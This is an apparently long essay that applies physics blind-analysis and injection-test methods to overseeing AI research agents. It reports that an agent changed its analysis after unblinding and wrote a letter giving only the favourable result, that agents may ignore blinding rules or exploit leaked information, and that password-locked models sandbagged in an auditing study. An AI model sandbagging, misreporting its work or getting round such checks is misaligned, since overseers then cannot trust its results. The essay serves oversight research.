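Physicists can also reveal the data a little at a time, starting where a signal is least likely. *Experimental and Phenomenological Investigations of the MiniBooNE Anomaly* (2023) describes how physicists did this at MicroBooNE, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab. Their classifier scored events from 0 to 1, and they first looked at events with middling scores or middling energies. They looked at the low-energy events with scores above 0.95, where the signal would be, only after the earlier events agreed with the prediction.

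Blind analysis works better if the physicists decide in advance what would make them stop. *Through Iron & Ice* (2022) lists such rules for a search with the IceCube detector at the South Pole. A computer fitted the real data without showing the result, then compared the quality of the fit with 10,000 pseudo-experiments. A p-value of 0.05 would have stopped the process, but the p-value was 0.82. The physicists would also have stopped if six or more of the 260 bins (groups of events) had deviated by more than 3 sigma, but none did.

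Analysts at STAR, an experiment at Brookhaven, wanted to compare collisions of two kinds of atomic nuclei. They first received files in which the two kinds were mixed, so they could test everything except the difference between them. According to *Status of CME Search Before Isobar Collisions and Methods of Blind Analysis* (2020), they then froze their code, and the findings from the separated data were to be published directly, without alteration. Some experts had to see unblinded data early to calibrate the detector, and *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (2019) requires them to stay out of the blind physics analyses.

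### What blinding costs

Not every scientist thinks blinding is necessary. Symmetry notes that blind analyses are harder to design and take longer, and that some people spend time on fake data, which can feel like a waste. Looking at the answer is also sensible in one respect, because a result that contradicts many earlier ones is more likely to be wrong and so deserves more checking. But physicists who check only surprising results will leave mistakes in the unsurprising ones.

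The objection Klein and Roodman take most seriously is that physicists may miss something they did not expect. They quote a physicist whose team was looking for a rare pion decay. An earlier experiment had found that it happened at most about one time in a million, so the team concentrated on reducing backgrounds. Then the team heard that physicists at CERN had seen the decay about a hundred times more often than that. The team could have seen the signal in its own data on the first day. Klein and Roodman recommend hiding as little as possible and, where there is a risk of missing something unexpected, exploring part of the data openly.

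Blinding also makes it harder to judge a change. Some of the theorists who calculate the muon's magnetism have started to blind their work, and *Muon g-2* (2024) acknowledges that they will not see the full effect of a change or a new dataset until they unblind. Blinding removes only the bias that comes from wanting a particular answer. In 2011 the OPERA experiment used a blind analysis and still reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, because a cable was badly connected.

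How much these drawbacks matter depends on how many reasonable ways there are to do the analysis. An AI agent that can redo an entire analysis overnight can try many more variations than a physicist who needs weeks for each one, so the agent, or the person running it, has far more chances to stop at a convenient answer.

### Agents that run the whole analysis

Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, describe a framework from MIT called Just Furnish Context. A physicist writes a short prompt that says what to measure and where the data are, and AI agents do the rest. In the main runs every agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8. One coordinates the work and others carry it out in stages:

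1. They read published analyses, choose a method and define the signal region that must stay hidden.
2. They explore the data and simulations, write the event selection and estimate the backgrounds.
3. They run the full analysis on artificial data that match the prediction, and check that it recovers signals they have planted.
4. They run it on a random 10% of the real data in the signal region.
5. A human reads a summary and approves the unblinding, requests changes or stops the analysis.
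6. If the human approves, they run the analysis on all of the data and write it up.

Agent reviewers must approve the work at each stage. A "physics reviewer" sees only the prompt and the document under review. Moreno and colleagues withhold the framework's rules and earlier reviews so that it judges the work as an outside referee would. A "critical reviewer" gets the rules and checks the work against them line by line. A "plot validator" runs automatic checks for impossible results, such as a negative number of events. An arbiter combines their findings into a verdict but may not downgrade the validator's most serious warnings. Other reviewers suggest improvements or check the references and layout.

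A typical analysis took about 10 hours, including waits for usage limits to reset. The agents repeated five kinds of measurement on data from ALEPH, an experiment at CERN's previous collider, and one on public CMS data. Nine of their results can be compared with published values. The pull is the difference between the agents' value and the published one, divided by their combined uncertainty.

| Quantity | Published value | Agents' value | Pull | Agents' uncertainty relative to published |
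|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 | 13 times |
| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 | 3 times |
| Peak rate of Z decays to quarks (nanobarns) | 41.56 ± 0.06 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 | 12 times |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 | 21 times |
| Share of these Z decays that give bottom quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 | 16 times |
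| Asymmetry in the direction of bottom quarks | 0.093 ± 0.005 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 | 5 times |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | +0.8 | 5 times |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 | 22 times |
| Higgs-to-tau signal strength | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 | 3 times |

Eight of the nine are within two pulls of the published value. This is less impressive than it sounds because the agents' uncertainties are 3 to 22 times larger than the published ones and, as Moreno and colleagues warn, a wide uncertainty makes a small pull easy to get. For example, the agents' value for the strong force is nearly 10% too low, but its uncertainty is 17%. Some of the extra uncertainty comes from the public data, which lack many of the original experiments' calibrations.

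The exception is the width of the Z boson, at −3.4. In their report, the agents trace the problem to the runs in which the collider's energy was slightly above or below the Z mass, where they had not fully corrected for the share of events their selection lost. Moreno and colleagues found this pattern in all of the analyses, where agents often diagnosed a problem correctly but did not fix it.

One ALEPH measurement had no published value to compare with. It maps how quarks radiate energy as they turn into jets, and it may be the first of its kind from electron–positron collisions. In the first draft, the agents claimed that the data excluded several standard simulations "at high significance". The agent reviewers found that this claim resulted from treating related uncertainties too simply, and it was removed. Moreno and colleagues present the measurement as a candidate for other physicists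 to check.

They also repeated the Higgs analysis once with an agent based on GPT-5.5 and once with Claude Fable 5. The original model and GPT-5.5 gave results near or somewhat above the expected value, while Fable 5's best fit was below zero, though still within about one standard deviation of the expected value. One run per model is too few to tell how much of this spread comes from the models and how much from chance. But anyone who ran all three and reported only the most plausible-looking result would bring back the bias that blinding was meant to remove.

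### A change made after unblinding

The Higgs analysis looked for Higgs bosons that decay to two tau particles, which are heavier relatives of the muon. Its result is a signal strength, the measured rate divided by the predicted rate. Physicists expect a value of 1, and 0 would mean no signal.

The first fit after unblinding gave 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then changed how the fit treated one background, pairs of top quarks. The fit had used a 35% uncertainty on the simulated number of top pairs, a figure that Moreno and colleagues call arbitrary. The agent had measured this number directly in a control region rich in top quarks, but had not used the measurement in the fit. When it did, the number of top pairs fell to about 65% of the simulated number. With less background, the fit attributed more of the data to signal, and the result rose to 1.20 ± 1.13.

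Moreno and colleagues call this a correction, and there are good reasons to agree. A measurement is better than an arbitrary assumption. The control region also excludes the events that the agent used to look for the Higgs boson, so the agent did not have to tune anything to the result. A separate rebuild of the statistical model in CMS's own software gave nearly the same answer. That agreement confirms that the agent calculated the new model properly, but not that it would have made the change if the first answer had been different.

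The agent made the change after seeing a low value, and the change brought the value closer to the expected one. If the first fit had given 1.20 with the arbitrary 35%, the agent might still have noticed the unused measurement, or nobody might have looked for a problem. One run cannot show which would have happened. Even if the change was right, stopping bias occurs in this kind of situation.

Physicists disagree about how strict to be. For Junk and Lyons, a procedure is fully blind only if the collaboration accepts the result without changing any step after unblinding. Klein and Roodman are more lenient. They see no reason to publish a result that everyone knows is wrong, and suggest that physicists report what they did after unblinding. *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (2024), a theoretical calculation of the muon's magnetism, does this. It reports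 that four changes made after unblinding raised the result by 0.14%, less than a third of its uncertainty. Moreno and colleagues also give both Higgs values in their main text. But in the journal-style letter that the agents wrote about the analysis, they give only 1.20 and present its agreement with the published value as a success, so someone who read only the letter would not know that there had been an earlier answer.

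The change hardly matters here, because the first value had a pull of about −0.5 and the second +0.2, and either would have counted as one of the eight successes. In a more precise measurement, the same habit could turn a disagreement into an agreement.

The 10% sample was too small to reveal the problem. It would contain about 2,700 of the 27,240 selected events, and only about 7 of the 71 in the category where the signal stands out most clearly. The statistical uncertainty would grow from 0.23 to about 0.7. Even if the systematic uncertainty stayed at 1.10, the total would be about 1.3, too large to reveal a shift of 0.86. The agent reviewers or the human could have caught the problem earlier by asking why a background the agent had measured was missing from the fit.

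Physicists cannot forget a result they have seen, but an overseer of AI agents can consult a new agent that has not seen it. Each agent in Just Furnish Context starts without any memory of the others' work. The overseer could show a new agent both ways of treating the top-quark background, leave out the two results, and ask which is better. If the agent chose the direct measurement, the overseer would have a reason for the change that did not depend on the results.

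### Telling an agent not to look

Just Furnish Context blinds its agents by telling them to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved." The agents could reach the data, since they drew the 10% sample from the signal region themselves. Moreno and colleagues report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. For example, an agent keeps using fixed font sizes in its plots after being told not to. An agent that overlooks the blinding instruction in the same way would ruin the blinding and might not mention it.

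Physicists rely on trust too. CMS says of its own signal regions that "you just don't peek". But Klein and Roodman claim only that blinding guards against unintentional bias, and some AI agents try to find out how people will grade them, so an overseer cannot assume that an agent's bias is unintentional. The locked clock at Fermilab is a better model. An overseer could keep the signal-region data on a computer that the agents cannot reach, run their finished code there and return only the result. This makes debugging harder because the agents cannot see what went wrong on the real data, though releasing a small sample first would help.

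An agent that knows which answer people hope for, and which choices tend to push the result that way, can favor those choices without seeing the data. KTeV's random sign would not prevent this, because an agent can often work out from theory which way a choice will push the result. Even with blinding, someone still has to review the agent's choices.

### Blinding AI research more generally

The most direct use of blind analysis is to freeze an AI system's method before anyone sees the result. Suppose an agent claims to have a training method that makes models more honest. The overseer could ask it to commit in advance to its code, its measure of honesty, the number of training runs and the allowed reasons for discarding a run. A separate program would then run the final test. The overseer can check that the code has not changed without understanding it, so this approach suits the oversight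 of work that people cannot follow. Hidden test datasets use the same idea. In the weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, the agents got a score after every submission and could keep whatever raised it.

Fixing the method in advance is harder in early research, because nobody knows yet which method is right. Physicists often deal with this by dividing the data. *A Direct Detection Search for Hidden Sector New Particles* (2021) includes the option of developing the analysis on a small fraction of the data, then applying it unchanged to the full set. An agent could likewise explore freely on part of the data, as long as the final test includes enough data that it has never seen.

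Physicists normally hide the measured value from themselves but know the expected one. Overseers of an AI system can instead hide the answer they hope for from the system, which may otherwise pick up what its user wants to hear. Klein and Roodman begin their review with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading unconscious cues from the people watching. When nobody in the room knew both numbers in a problem, he could no longer answer correctly. An overseer can remove some of these cues by asking neutral questions, or by randomly labelling the items being compared A and B, much as STAR mixed its two kinds of collisions. But the system may have learned the expected answer in training, and the prompt for the Higgs analysis even named the published CMS papers. This kind of blinding therefore works best on new questions, where overseers also have no known answer to check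 against.

Overseers could also hide from graders who or what wrote a piece of work, so that a model does not favour its own output and a person does not trust a famous system too much. Just Furnish Context does not test this. Its reviewers were copies of the model that did the analysis, and hiding the author's name would not have stopped them from missing the same errors. A grader might also recognise the author's style. Overseers who want to use a system's track record need to know which system did the work, so they should see its name once grading is finished.

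Nobody has yet measured how much blind analysis helps with AI. Moreno and colleagues did not run the same analyses without blinding, so we don't know whether the agents would have done worse.

Some tasks have no quantity to hide. Klein and Roodman point out that none of their methods work if people have to find signals by inspecting events one at a time, and much of what AI systems produce needs that sort of inspection. A reviewer cannot judge a research plan or a software design without reading it. With a mathematical proof, everyone knows the conclusion from the start, and hiding it would not make the steps easier to check. Before reading a plan or design, the overseer can at least write down what a good one would have to contain, so that a persuasive document does not influence the standard used to judge it.

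## Injected signals and sealed test worlds

Blinding stops physicists from steering a result, but a method they fixed in advance can still be wrong. They check the method with an injection test, in which they plant a signal of known size in the data, run the unchanged analysis and compare the result with what they planted.

To test a measurement, physicists plant a known signal many times and calculate the pull each time, which is the measured value minus the true value, divided by the stated uncertainty. The pulls should average zero and scatter by about 1. An average of 0.5 would mean that the method is biased, and a scatter of 2 would mean that the stated uncertainties are half as large as they should be. To test a search, physicists count how many of the planted signals the analysis finds. If it finds 800 out of 1,000, a real signal of the same kind would have an 80% chance of being found,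 so physicists can set a limit on such signals even when the search finds none. If the data contained 2.9 such signals on average, the search would find 2.3 on average, and the probability of finding none would be e^−2.3, or 10%. Physicists who find none can therefore say with 90% confidence that the average is below 2.9.

### LIGO's hidden signals

The best-known injection tests come from the search for gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime from events such as the merger of two black holes. LIGO looks for them with two detectors in the United States, at Hanford and Livingston. Each detector compares the lengths of its two four-kilometre arms, which have mirrors at their ends. A passing wave changes the difference in length by much less than the width of a proton.

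*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to plant a signal. In a software injection, physicists add the expected pattern to the recorded data. They can do this many times, so they use it to measure how often the search succeeds. In a hardware injection, they push one of the mirrors with a laser so that the detector responds as it would to a real wave. The planted signal then passes through the control system and the calibration as well as the analysis, and physicists use it to check that the software injections are realistic. A badly connected cable like the one at OPERA would not affect a software injection, because the planted signal never travels through the cable. Hardware injections also have limits, because the laser is too weak to imitate the final moments of some neutron-star mergers.

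LIGO and its European partner Virgo have also planted signals without telling the analysts. In 2007, the first list of candidates missed a planted merger. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) explains that earthquakes near Sumatra had shaken the Livingston detector, and that a rule for excluding unreliable data had removed the whole period. The planted signal did stand out in the excluded data. The physicists had planned to search those data for strong candidates too, but they learned about the planted signal before doing so. They thought they would probably have pursued the candidate and ruled out the earthquakes as its cause, but they could no longer test this blind.

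The next test began on 16 September 2010, when the alert system picked up a strong signal. In Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, the LIGO physicists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein recall that only about five people knew whether it was real. To estimate how often noise could produce such a signal, the other researchers shifted the data from one detector in time against the data from the other, so that any match had to be an accident. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that they built up the equivalent of 200,000 years of data and found five matches at least as strong, or one in 40,000 years. Correcting for the six categories of event they had searched raised the rate to one in 7,000 years. The probability of such an accident during the search was about 7 in 100,000, or 3.8 sigma.

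The collaborations spent six months checking the signal without knowing that it was fake. They wrote a paper that claimed "evidence" for a direct detection, and in March 2011 they voted unanimously that the work was good enough to announce. After the vote, the director of LIGO opened an envelope and told them that the signal had been injected.

Some of the paper's conclusions did not match the signal the injectors had meant to plant. The physicists had found two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, but the injectors had intended a black hole and a neutron star somewhere else. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves*, the injectors had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a sign error at one detector. Once the physicists allowed for these bugs, their analysis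 gave the right values. The errors were in the planted signal, so people who plant test cases have to check those cases too.

Kanner and Weinstein think that the possibility of a fake reduced bias in both directions. Physicists who hoped for a discovery had reason to doubt it, and those who thought the detectors were too weak had to consider that they might be wrong. When LIGO detected its first real wave in September 2015, the physicists reused the 2010 checklist, but they also had to rule out another injection, including one by a disgruntled former colleague. Biwer and colleagues report that LIGO made no blind injections in that observing run and planned no more.

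In the 2010 test, a large collaboration recognised a planted signal and agreed on what to say about it. Because the test used only one signal, it could not establish how often the collaboration would get this right.

### Testing an AI agent on many hidden truths

People often check an AI agent's physics analysis by comparing it with a published one. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data*, used OpenAI's Codex to measure how often collisions produce J/ψ particles. Across 39 ranges of momentum and angle, the ratio of the new value to the published one averaged 1.000, with a typical spread of about 21%. However, the agent had studied the published paper and its tables before it started, and physicists reviewed every stage. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would do alone on an unanswered question.

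In *COLLIDER-BENCH*, Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce predictions from published searches. They withheld the reference values, but some of these appear in the papers or supplementary material, so the researchers had another AI model inspect each agent's files for copied or invented numbers.

Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HEP-Ex-Bench*, got around this problem by changing the truth. Their team includes the physicists behind Just Furnish Context. The test has four steps:

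1. An agent gets a task, a simulated dataset (the public world), the standard simulation and access to the web. It has up to 7.5 hours to write an analysis pipeline.
2. The evaluators freeze the pipeline.
3. They run it offline on sealed worlds, simulated datasets whose true values the agent has never seen.
4. They compare its results with the planted truths and with an expert analysis of the same worlds.

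An agent that remembers the Higgs boson's mass as 125 GeV will be wrong in a world where the mass is 115 GeV. The amount of signal also varies, and some worlds have none. The number of background events varies by more than the size of the signal, so the size of a dataset does not reveal how much signal it contains.

The evaluators also change the detector. Each world in the lepton and Higgs tasks has one of 13 detector profiles, which alter the measured momenta of particles and the chance of recognising them. A pipeline that reuses corrections from the public world will therefore give wrong results in many of the others, so it has to measure the corrections again in each world.

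| Task | What the pipeline has to measure | Sealed worlds |
|---|---|---|
| HiggsLepMass | Mass and signal strength of the Higgs boson, from decays to four electrons or muons | 40 |
| HiggsWidth | Width of the Higgs boson relative to the prediction, and its signal strength | 30 |
| LepCalib | Corrections to the simulation of electrons and muons | 10 |
| JetCalib | Corrections to the energy of jets and to how precisely the detector measures it | 32 (10 in the main text) |

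### A score that rewards honest uncertainties

In each world, the analysis gives a value x and an uncertainty σ. Together they define a normal curve, which assigns a probability density to every possible true value. If the planted truth is t and the pull is z = (x − t)/σ, the density at the truth is

p(t) = e^(−z²/2) / (σ√(2π)).

A good analysis puts a high density there. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a penalty:

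−ln p(t) = ln σ + z²/2 + ½ ln(2π).

Novák and colleagues subtract the same expression for the expert reference, with its uncertainty σ_ref and a pull of 1. The constant cancels, which leaves

Δ = ln(σ/σ_ref) + (z² − 1)/2.

At the same precision as the reference, the penalty is 0 for a pull of 1, (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 for a pull of 2, and (9 − 1)/2 = 4 for a pull of 3, and it grows without limit as the pull increases.

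An agent can lower the first term by claiming a smaller uncertainty, but this increases the pull. Suppose the agent's values are unbiased and really scatter around the truth by s. Then z² averages s²/σ², and the average penalty is

ln(σ/σ_ref) + (s²/σ² − 1)/2.

The slope of this expression with respect to σ is 1/σ − s²/σ³, which is zero only when σ = s. The agent therefore does best, on average, by stating its real uncertainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best average score.

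The final score is e^(−2Δ), which Novák and colleagues give as a percentage of the reference's score. The factor of 2 lets them translate scores into amounts of data. An honest analysis with twice the reference's uncertainty scores 25%, and the reference would have that same uncertainty with a quarter of the data. The next table shows the formula's scores for an agent that is as accurate as the reference but misstates its uncertainty.

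| Stated uncertainty | Average penalty | Score at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the real one | 2.90 | 0.3% |
| Half | 0.81 | 20% |
| Correct | 0 | 100% |
| Double | 0.32 | 53% |
| Three times | 0.65 | 27% |

Understating is worse than overstating by the same factor, which suits physicists' concern about false discoveries.

A small bias is hard to detect in a single world. But if every value is off by half a sigma in the same direction, the combined result from 40 worlds is off by 0.5 × √40, or about 3.2 sigma. Novák and colleagues therefore add a term that, on average, doubles the penalty for a bias that all worlds share. They also add smaller penalties for faults that a reviewer would criticise, such as a statistical model that fits the data badly or leaves out a standard source of uncertainty.

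### What the agents achieved

Novák and colleagues tested eleven models. They ran each model three times with each of three prompts, for a total of 99 sessions per task. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the reference's score over the four tasks, GPT 6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. No open-weight model averaged more than 10%. Six sessions, all with Gemini 4 Argon, beat the reference on jet calibration, but no session matched it on the other three tasks.

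Three sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 on HiggsLepMass, with the same prompt and settings, scored from 8% to 89%, so an overseer could easily misjudge a model from one session. Neither a detailed plan written by experts nor the highest reasoning setting, which doubled the cost, raised the leading models' scores. At the lowest setting, however, no session scored above 11%. An overseer who needs one good analysis can run several sessions and test each pipeline, but should then confirm the best one on new worlds, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck.

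Agents understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them. Planting many true values lets evaluators distinguish overstated uncertainties from luck, which was impossible in the Just Furnish Context results because each quantity had only one published value. On jet calibration, many agents claimed more precision than the reference, but on average the penalty for their larger pulls outweighed the benefit of the added precision.

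Some failures could be detected without knowing the true answer. Low-scoring HiggsLepMass sessions often produced statistical models that did not fit the data, and anyone could check the fit in a real analysis.

### Deliberately flawed submissions

Novák and colleagues also tested the test. They took the expert analysis and, in most cases, changed one thing to make it wrong.

| Task | Flaw | Score relative to the reference |
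|---|---|---|
| HiggsLepMass | States uncertainties three times too large | 88% |
| HiggsLepMass | Ignores part of the data | 76% |
| HiggsLepMass | Understates its uncertainties | 34% |
| HiggsLepMass | Does not calibrate electrons and muons | 4% |
| HiggsLepMass | Crashes on more than half of the worlds | 1% |
| HiggsLepMass | Reports a memorised value | Under 1% |
| LepCalib | Fabricates calibration data | 69% |

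A test needs many worlds to reliably catch a memorised answer, because a pipeline that always answers 125 GeV beats the expert on a single world with the standard Higgs mass. In a simplified simulation of seven kinds of flawed analysis, some kinds beat the reference up to 35% of the time when tested on one world. This fell to about 3% or less with ten worlds and to under 0.5% with twenty.

The 88% is surprising, because the formula gives 27% for uncertainties three times too large. It is this high because in this task Novák and colleagues recalculate the uncertainty from the statistical model that the agent delivers, instead of taking it from the agent's report, and this submission's model was sound. Another term compares the report with the model, but penalises stated uncertainties only when they are too small. The missing 12% probably comes from a minor term for detector calibration with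 a weight of 0.1, since tripling the calibration uncertainties would give e^(−2 × 0.1 × 0.65), or 88%.

So the rule encourages honesty only in the numbers that evaluators score. Someone who relied on the overstated uncertainty would treat the measurement as if it used a ninth of the data. If a developer trained agents on this score, the agents might learn to overstate the uncertainties in their reports, because the score penalizes overstatement only slightly but understatement heavily. To avoid this, an overseer should score the numbers that people will use.

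The fabricated data concerned how often the detector recognises an electron or a muon. To measure this, physicists use Z bosons that decay to two electrons or two muons. They identify one of the pair by strict criteria, then check whether the software also recognises the other. The flawed submission counted a fifth of the failures as successes, which would turn a true rate of 80% into 84%. This spoiled only one of four groups of corrections, and the measurement score averages all four. Even if that group scored zero, the other three would keep the average at about 75%.

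In the detailed results, the fabrication was easy to locate because only the falsified corrections had large pulls. But the total score was 69%, higher than the best model's average over the four tasks, so an overseer who chose submissions by total score could prefer partly fabricated work to honest work of middling quality. Setting a minimum score for each part would be safer. Even then, fabrication would lower the score only if the invented numbers were inaccurate.

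### Judging work without following the method

The evaluators did not need to understand an agent's pipeline, because they had planted the truth themselves. Some of the jet calibrations that beat the reference fitted all the corrections together, while others followed the separate steps that CMS uses. Novák and colleagues could score both kinds without deciding which approach was better in theory. This is an advantage over sandwiching, which uses specialists' answers as the standard and so marks an AI system wrong when it is right and the specialists are not. With a planted truth, an overseer can find out that the system has done better than any available expert.

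The value of this approach depends on how realistic the planted cases are. In the six winning sessions, the agents' corrections to the jet energy scale were about as close to the truth as the expert's, but their stated uncertainties were about half as large. The expert analysis had allowed for larger modelling errors than the sealed worlds contained, so its larger uncertainties only lowered its score. Real data may contain such errors, in which case the agents' uncertainties could be too small. Novák and colleagues suggest adding worlds made with other simulation programs to cover this.

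Even with better test worlds, the overseer has to assume that the planted cases and the real question are exchangeable. LIGO checks part of this assumption by comparing software injections with hardware ones. An overseer could similarly run most tests on easy-to-make artificial cases and put a few through the full process used for real work. If an AI code reviewer caught 90% of the bugs in short test files but only 40% of the bugs engineers had planted in a working codebase, the overseer would know not to trust the 90% figure.

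Overseers who don't follow the method still need to know the subject. Novák and colleagues say that human experts still have to decide what should vary between worlds, by how much, and what a correct answer must contain. Overseers also need a way to produce data from a known truth. For example, someone checking an AI system that analyses drug trials could simulate trials in which the drug has a known effect, or none. It is much harder to produce a set of research plans whose true value is known.

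Finally, the truth has to stay hidden from the system being tested. ARIA, a British research funding agency, tested AI systems in virtual worlds run by a hidden simulator and found that capable agents used any source of information left open to them. Novák and colleagues checked their own security with ten hostile pipelines, some of which tried to read the truth, open a network connection or write files outside the run.

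### Finding planted flaws in AI work

An overseer can also plant mistakes in finished work and count how many a reviewer finds. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak deleted a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

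In principle, an overseer can use such a catch rate to estimate how many natural errors remain. If a reviewer catches 71% of the planted errors and finds 14 natural ones, there are probably about 20 natural errors in total (14/0.71), six of them still hidden. Litvak considers doing this separately for each type of error, but points out that the method fails for types that no system can catch. It also assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones of the same type. The systems caught nearly all of Litvak's first set of planted errors, and making a harder set took several attempts. The 71% therefore depends on which errors Litvak chose to plant as well as on GPT-5.5's ability. LIGO's physicists could use general relativity to calculate what a merger's signal should look like, but nobody has a comparable theory of the mistakes that AI systems make.

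GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch those 71 errors. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were correct, so the experiment measured missed errors but not false alarms. An overseer who wants to measure both also needs to include sound work in the test, for the same reason physicists need background-only data.

What reviewers see can matter a great deal. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Luo and colleagues on research produced by AI systems, some with naturally occurring flaws and some with induced ones. Audits based on the manuscript alone were 53.7% accurate on a balanced set of cases, where guessing would give 50%. With records of how the systems had done the work, accuracy rose to 81.5%. A reviewer who sees only the final paper may have almost no chance of noticing, for example, that an agent dropped an inconvenient run.

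### Finding planted flaws in AI models

Researchers can plant a flaw in the model itself. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during an evaluation. One team trained five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make auditors suspicious. A second team tried to tell which models were sandbagging.

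The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, still slightly worse than guessing. Including harmless models made the test more informative, because auditors who flagged every model would have had a perfect score if all of them had been sandbaggers.

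Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The planted flaw may also be unrealistic, because the first team trained the models directly to underperform unless a password appeared in the prompt. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might reveal its plan in its written reasoning and so be easier to catch, or it might resist the auditors' attempts to bring out its abilities.

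## Correcting for the number of places searched

Even a calibrated, blinded analysis that recovers planted signals will find false ones if physicists run it in enough places. Background alone produces an excess of 3 sigma or more in about 1 of every 740 places, so a physicist who checks 740 independent places should expect to find one. This is called the look-elsewhere effect, and it is much of the reason particle physicists ask for 5 sigma instead of 3.

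### Where the 5-sigma convention came from

In the 1960s, physicists often discovered particles by looking for bumps in histograms of mass. They photographed collisions in bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. For each combination of outgoing particles, they calculated the mass of whatever could have decayed into it. Rosenfeld (1968), in *Are There Any Far-Out Mesons or Baryons?*, estimated how many bumps chance alone would produce:

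- Physicists measured about 2 million collisions a year, which gave about 35 million combinations.
- A typical histogram held about 2,500 combinations, so they plotted roughly 15,000 histograms.
- Each histogram had about 40 bins, and a bump could be one, two or more bins wide. Rosenfeld counted only ten possible false bumps per histogram, to be conservative.

The total is 150,000, which Rosenfeld gave as "at least 100,000 potential bumps per year". With 100,000 chances a year, background should produce about 135 bumps of 3 sigma or more and about three of 4 sigma or more every year, but a 5-sigma bump only once in 35 years. Later experiments failed to confirm about as many claimed particles as Rosenfeld expected from chance.

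Rosenfeld's colleague Gerry Lynch wrote a program called GAME to test how well physicists could recognise chance bumps. When someone brought in a new 4-sigma peak, Lynch's group drew a smooth curve through the data, as if the peak were not real. GAME generated 100 fake histograms from this curve and printed them with the real one at a random position. Colleagues then picked the most surprising histogram, which was often one of the fakes. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) retells a story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about the program's first use. The experimenter picked two of the fakes as significant and dismissed all the other histograms, including his own.

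GAME is a proper statistical test. If the real histogram contains only background and the smooth curve is right, a colleague is as likely to pick any one of the fakes as the real histogram, so the probability of picking the real one is 1 in 101. Nobody needs to know what the colleague was looking for, or in how many places, because the colleague searches the fakes in the same way.

Rosenfeld concluded that theorists should wait for nearly 5 sigma. Experimenters could publish smaller bumps, but should treat them as "only a call for a repeat of the experiment". Doubling the data should raise a real 4-sigma bump to about 5.7 sigma (4 × √2), whereas a chance bump should fade, as an excess near 750 GeV at the LHC did in 2016. Experimenters had already seen five impressive bumps at the mass of a suspected particle, the kappa, but every attempt to confirm one had failed. Rosenfeld compared these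 bumps to flying saucers, which keep appearing in different places.

### From local to global significance

Rosenfeld could only estimate the number of chances for the whole field, but physicists can now calculate it for a single search. The local p-value is the probability that background alone would produce an excess at least as significant as the observed one at the same mass. The global p-value is the probability that background alone would produce such an excess anywhere in the range they searched. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one.

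Physicists can measure the global p-value directly by simulating the search many times with background only and counting how often the largest excess is at least as significant as the one observed. At 5 sigma this takes about 10 million simulations. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) presents a method that takes much less computation, based on earlier work by the statistician R. B. Davies.

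Let q(m) be the square of the local significance at mass m, counting only excesses. As m increases, q(m) traces a jagged curve. The curve can exceed a level c in only two ways: it starts above c, or it crosses c on the way up at least once. Therefore

p_global ≤ p_local + N(c),

where N(c) is the average number of upward crossings in background-only data. This holds because the probability of at least one crossing cannot be larger than the average number of crossings. At high levels, two crossings in the same dataset are so rare that the two sides are almost equal.

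Crossings at 5 sigma (c = 25) are too rare to count in a few simulations. But Davies had worked out how quickly they become rarer as the level rises. When the signal has a single unknown strength,

N(c) = N(c₀) × e^(−(c − c₀)/2).

Physicists can therefore count crossings at a low level c₀, where almost every simulation has several, and use that count to calculate the number at 5 sigma. Gross and Vitells counted an average of 4.34 crossings of c₀ = 0.5 per simulation in 100 simulations. At high significance, the global p-values they calculated from this average agreed closely with those from about a million simulated searches.

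Grosso and colleagues give an example in which physicists look for a narrow bump in 100,000 events. The range is 50 times as wide as the bump's standard deviation. On average there are about 4.6 crossings of 0.5, so at 5 sigma

N(25) = 4.6 × e^(−12.25) ≈ 0.000022.

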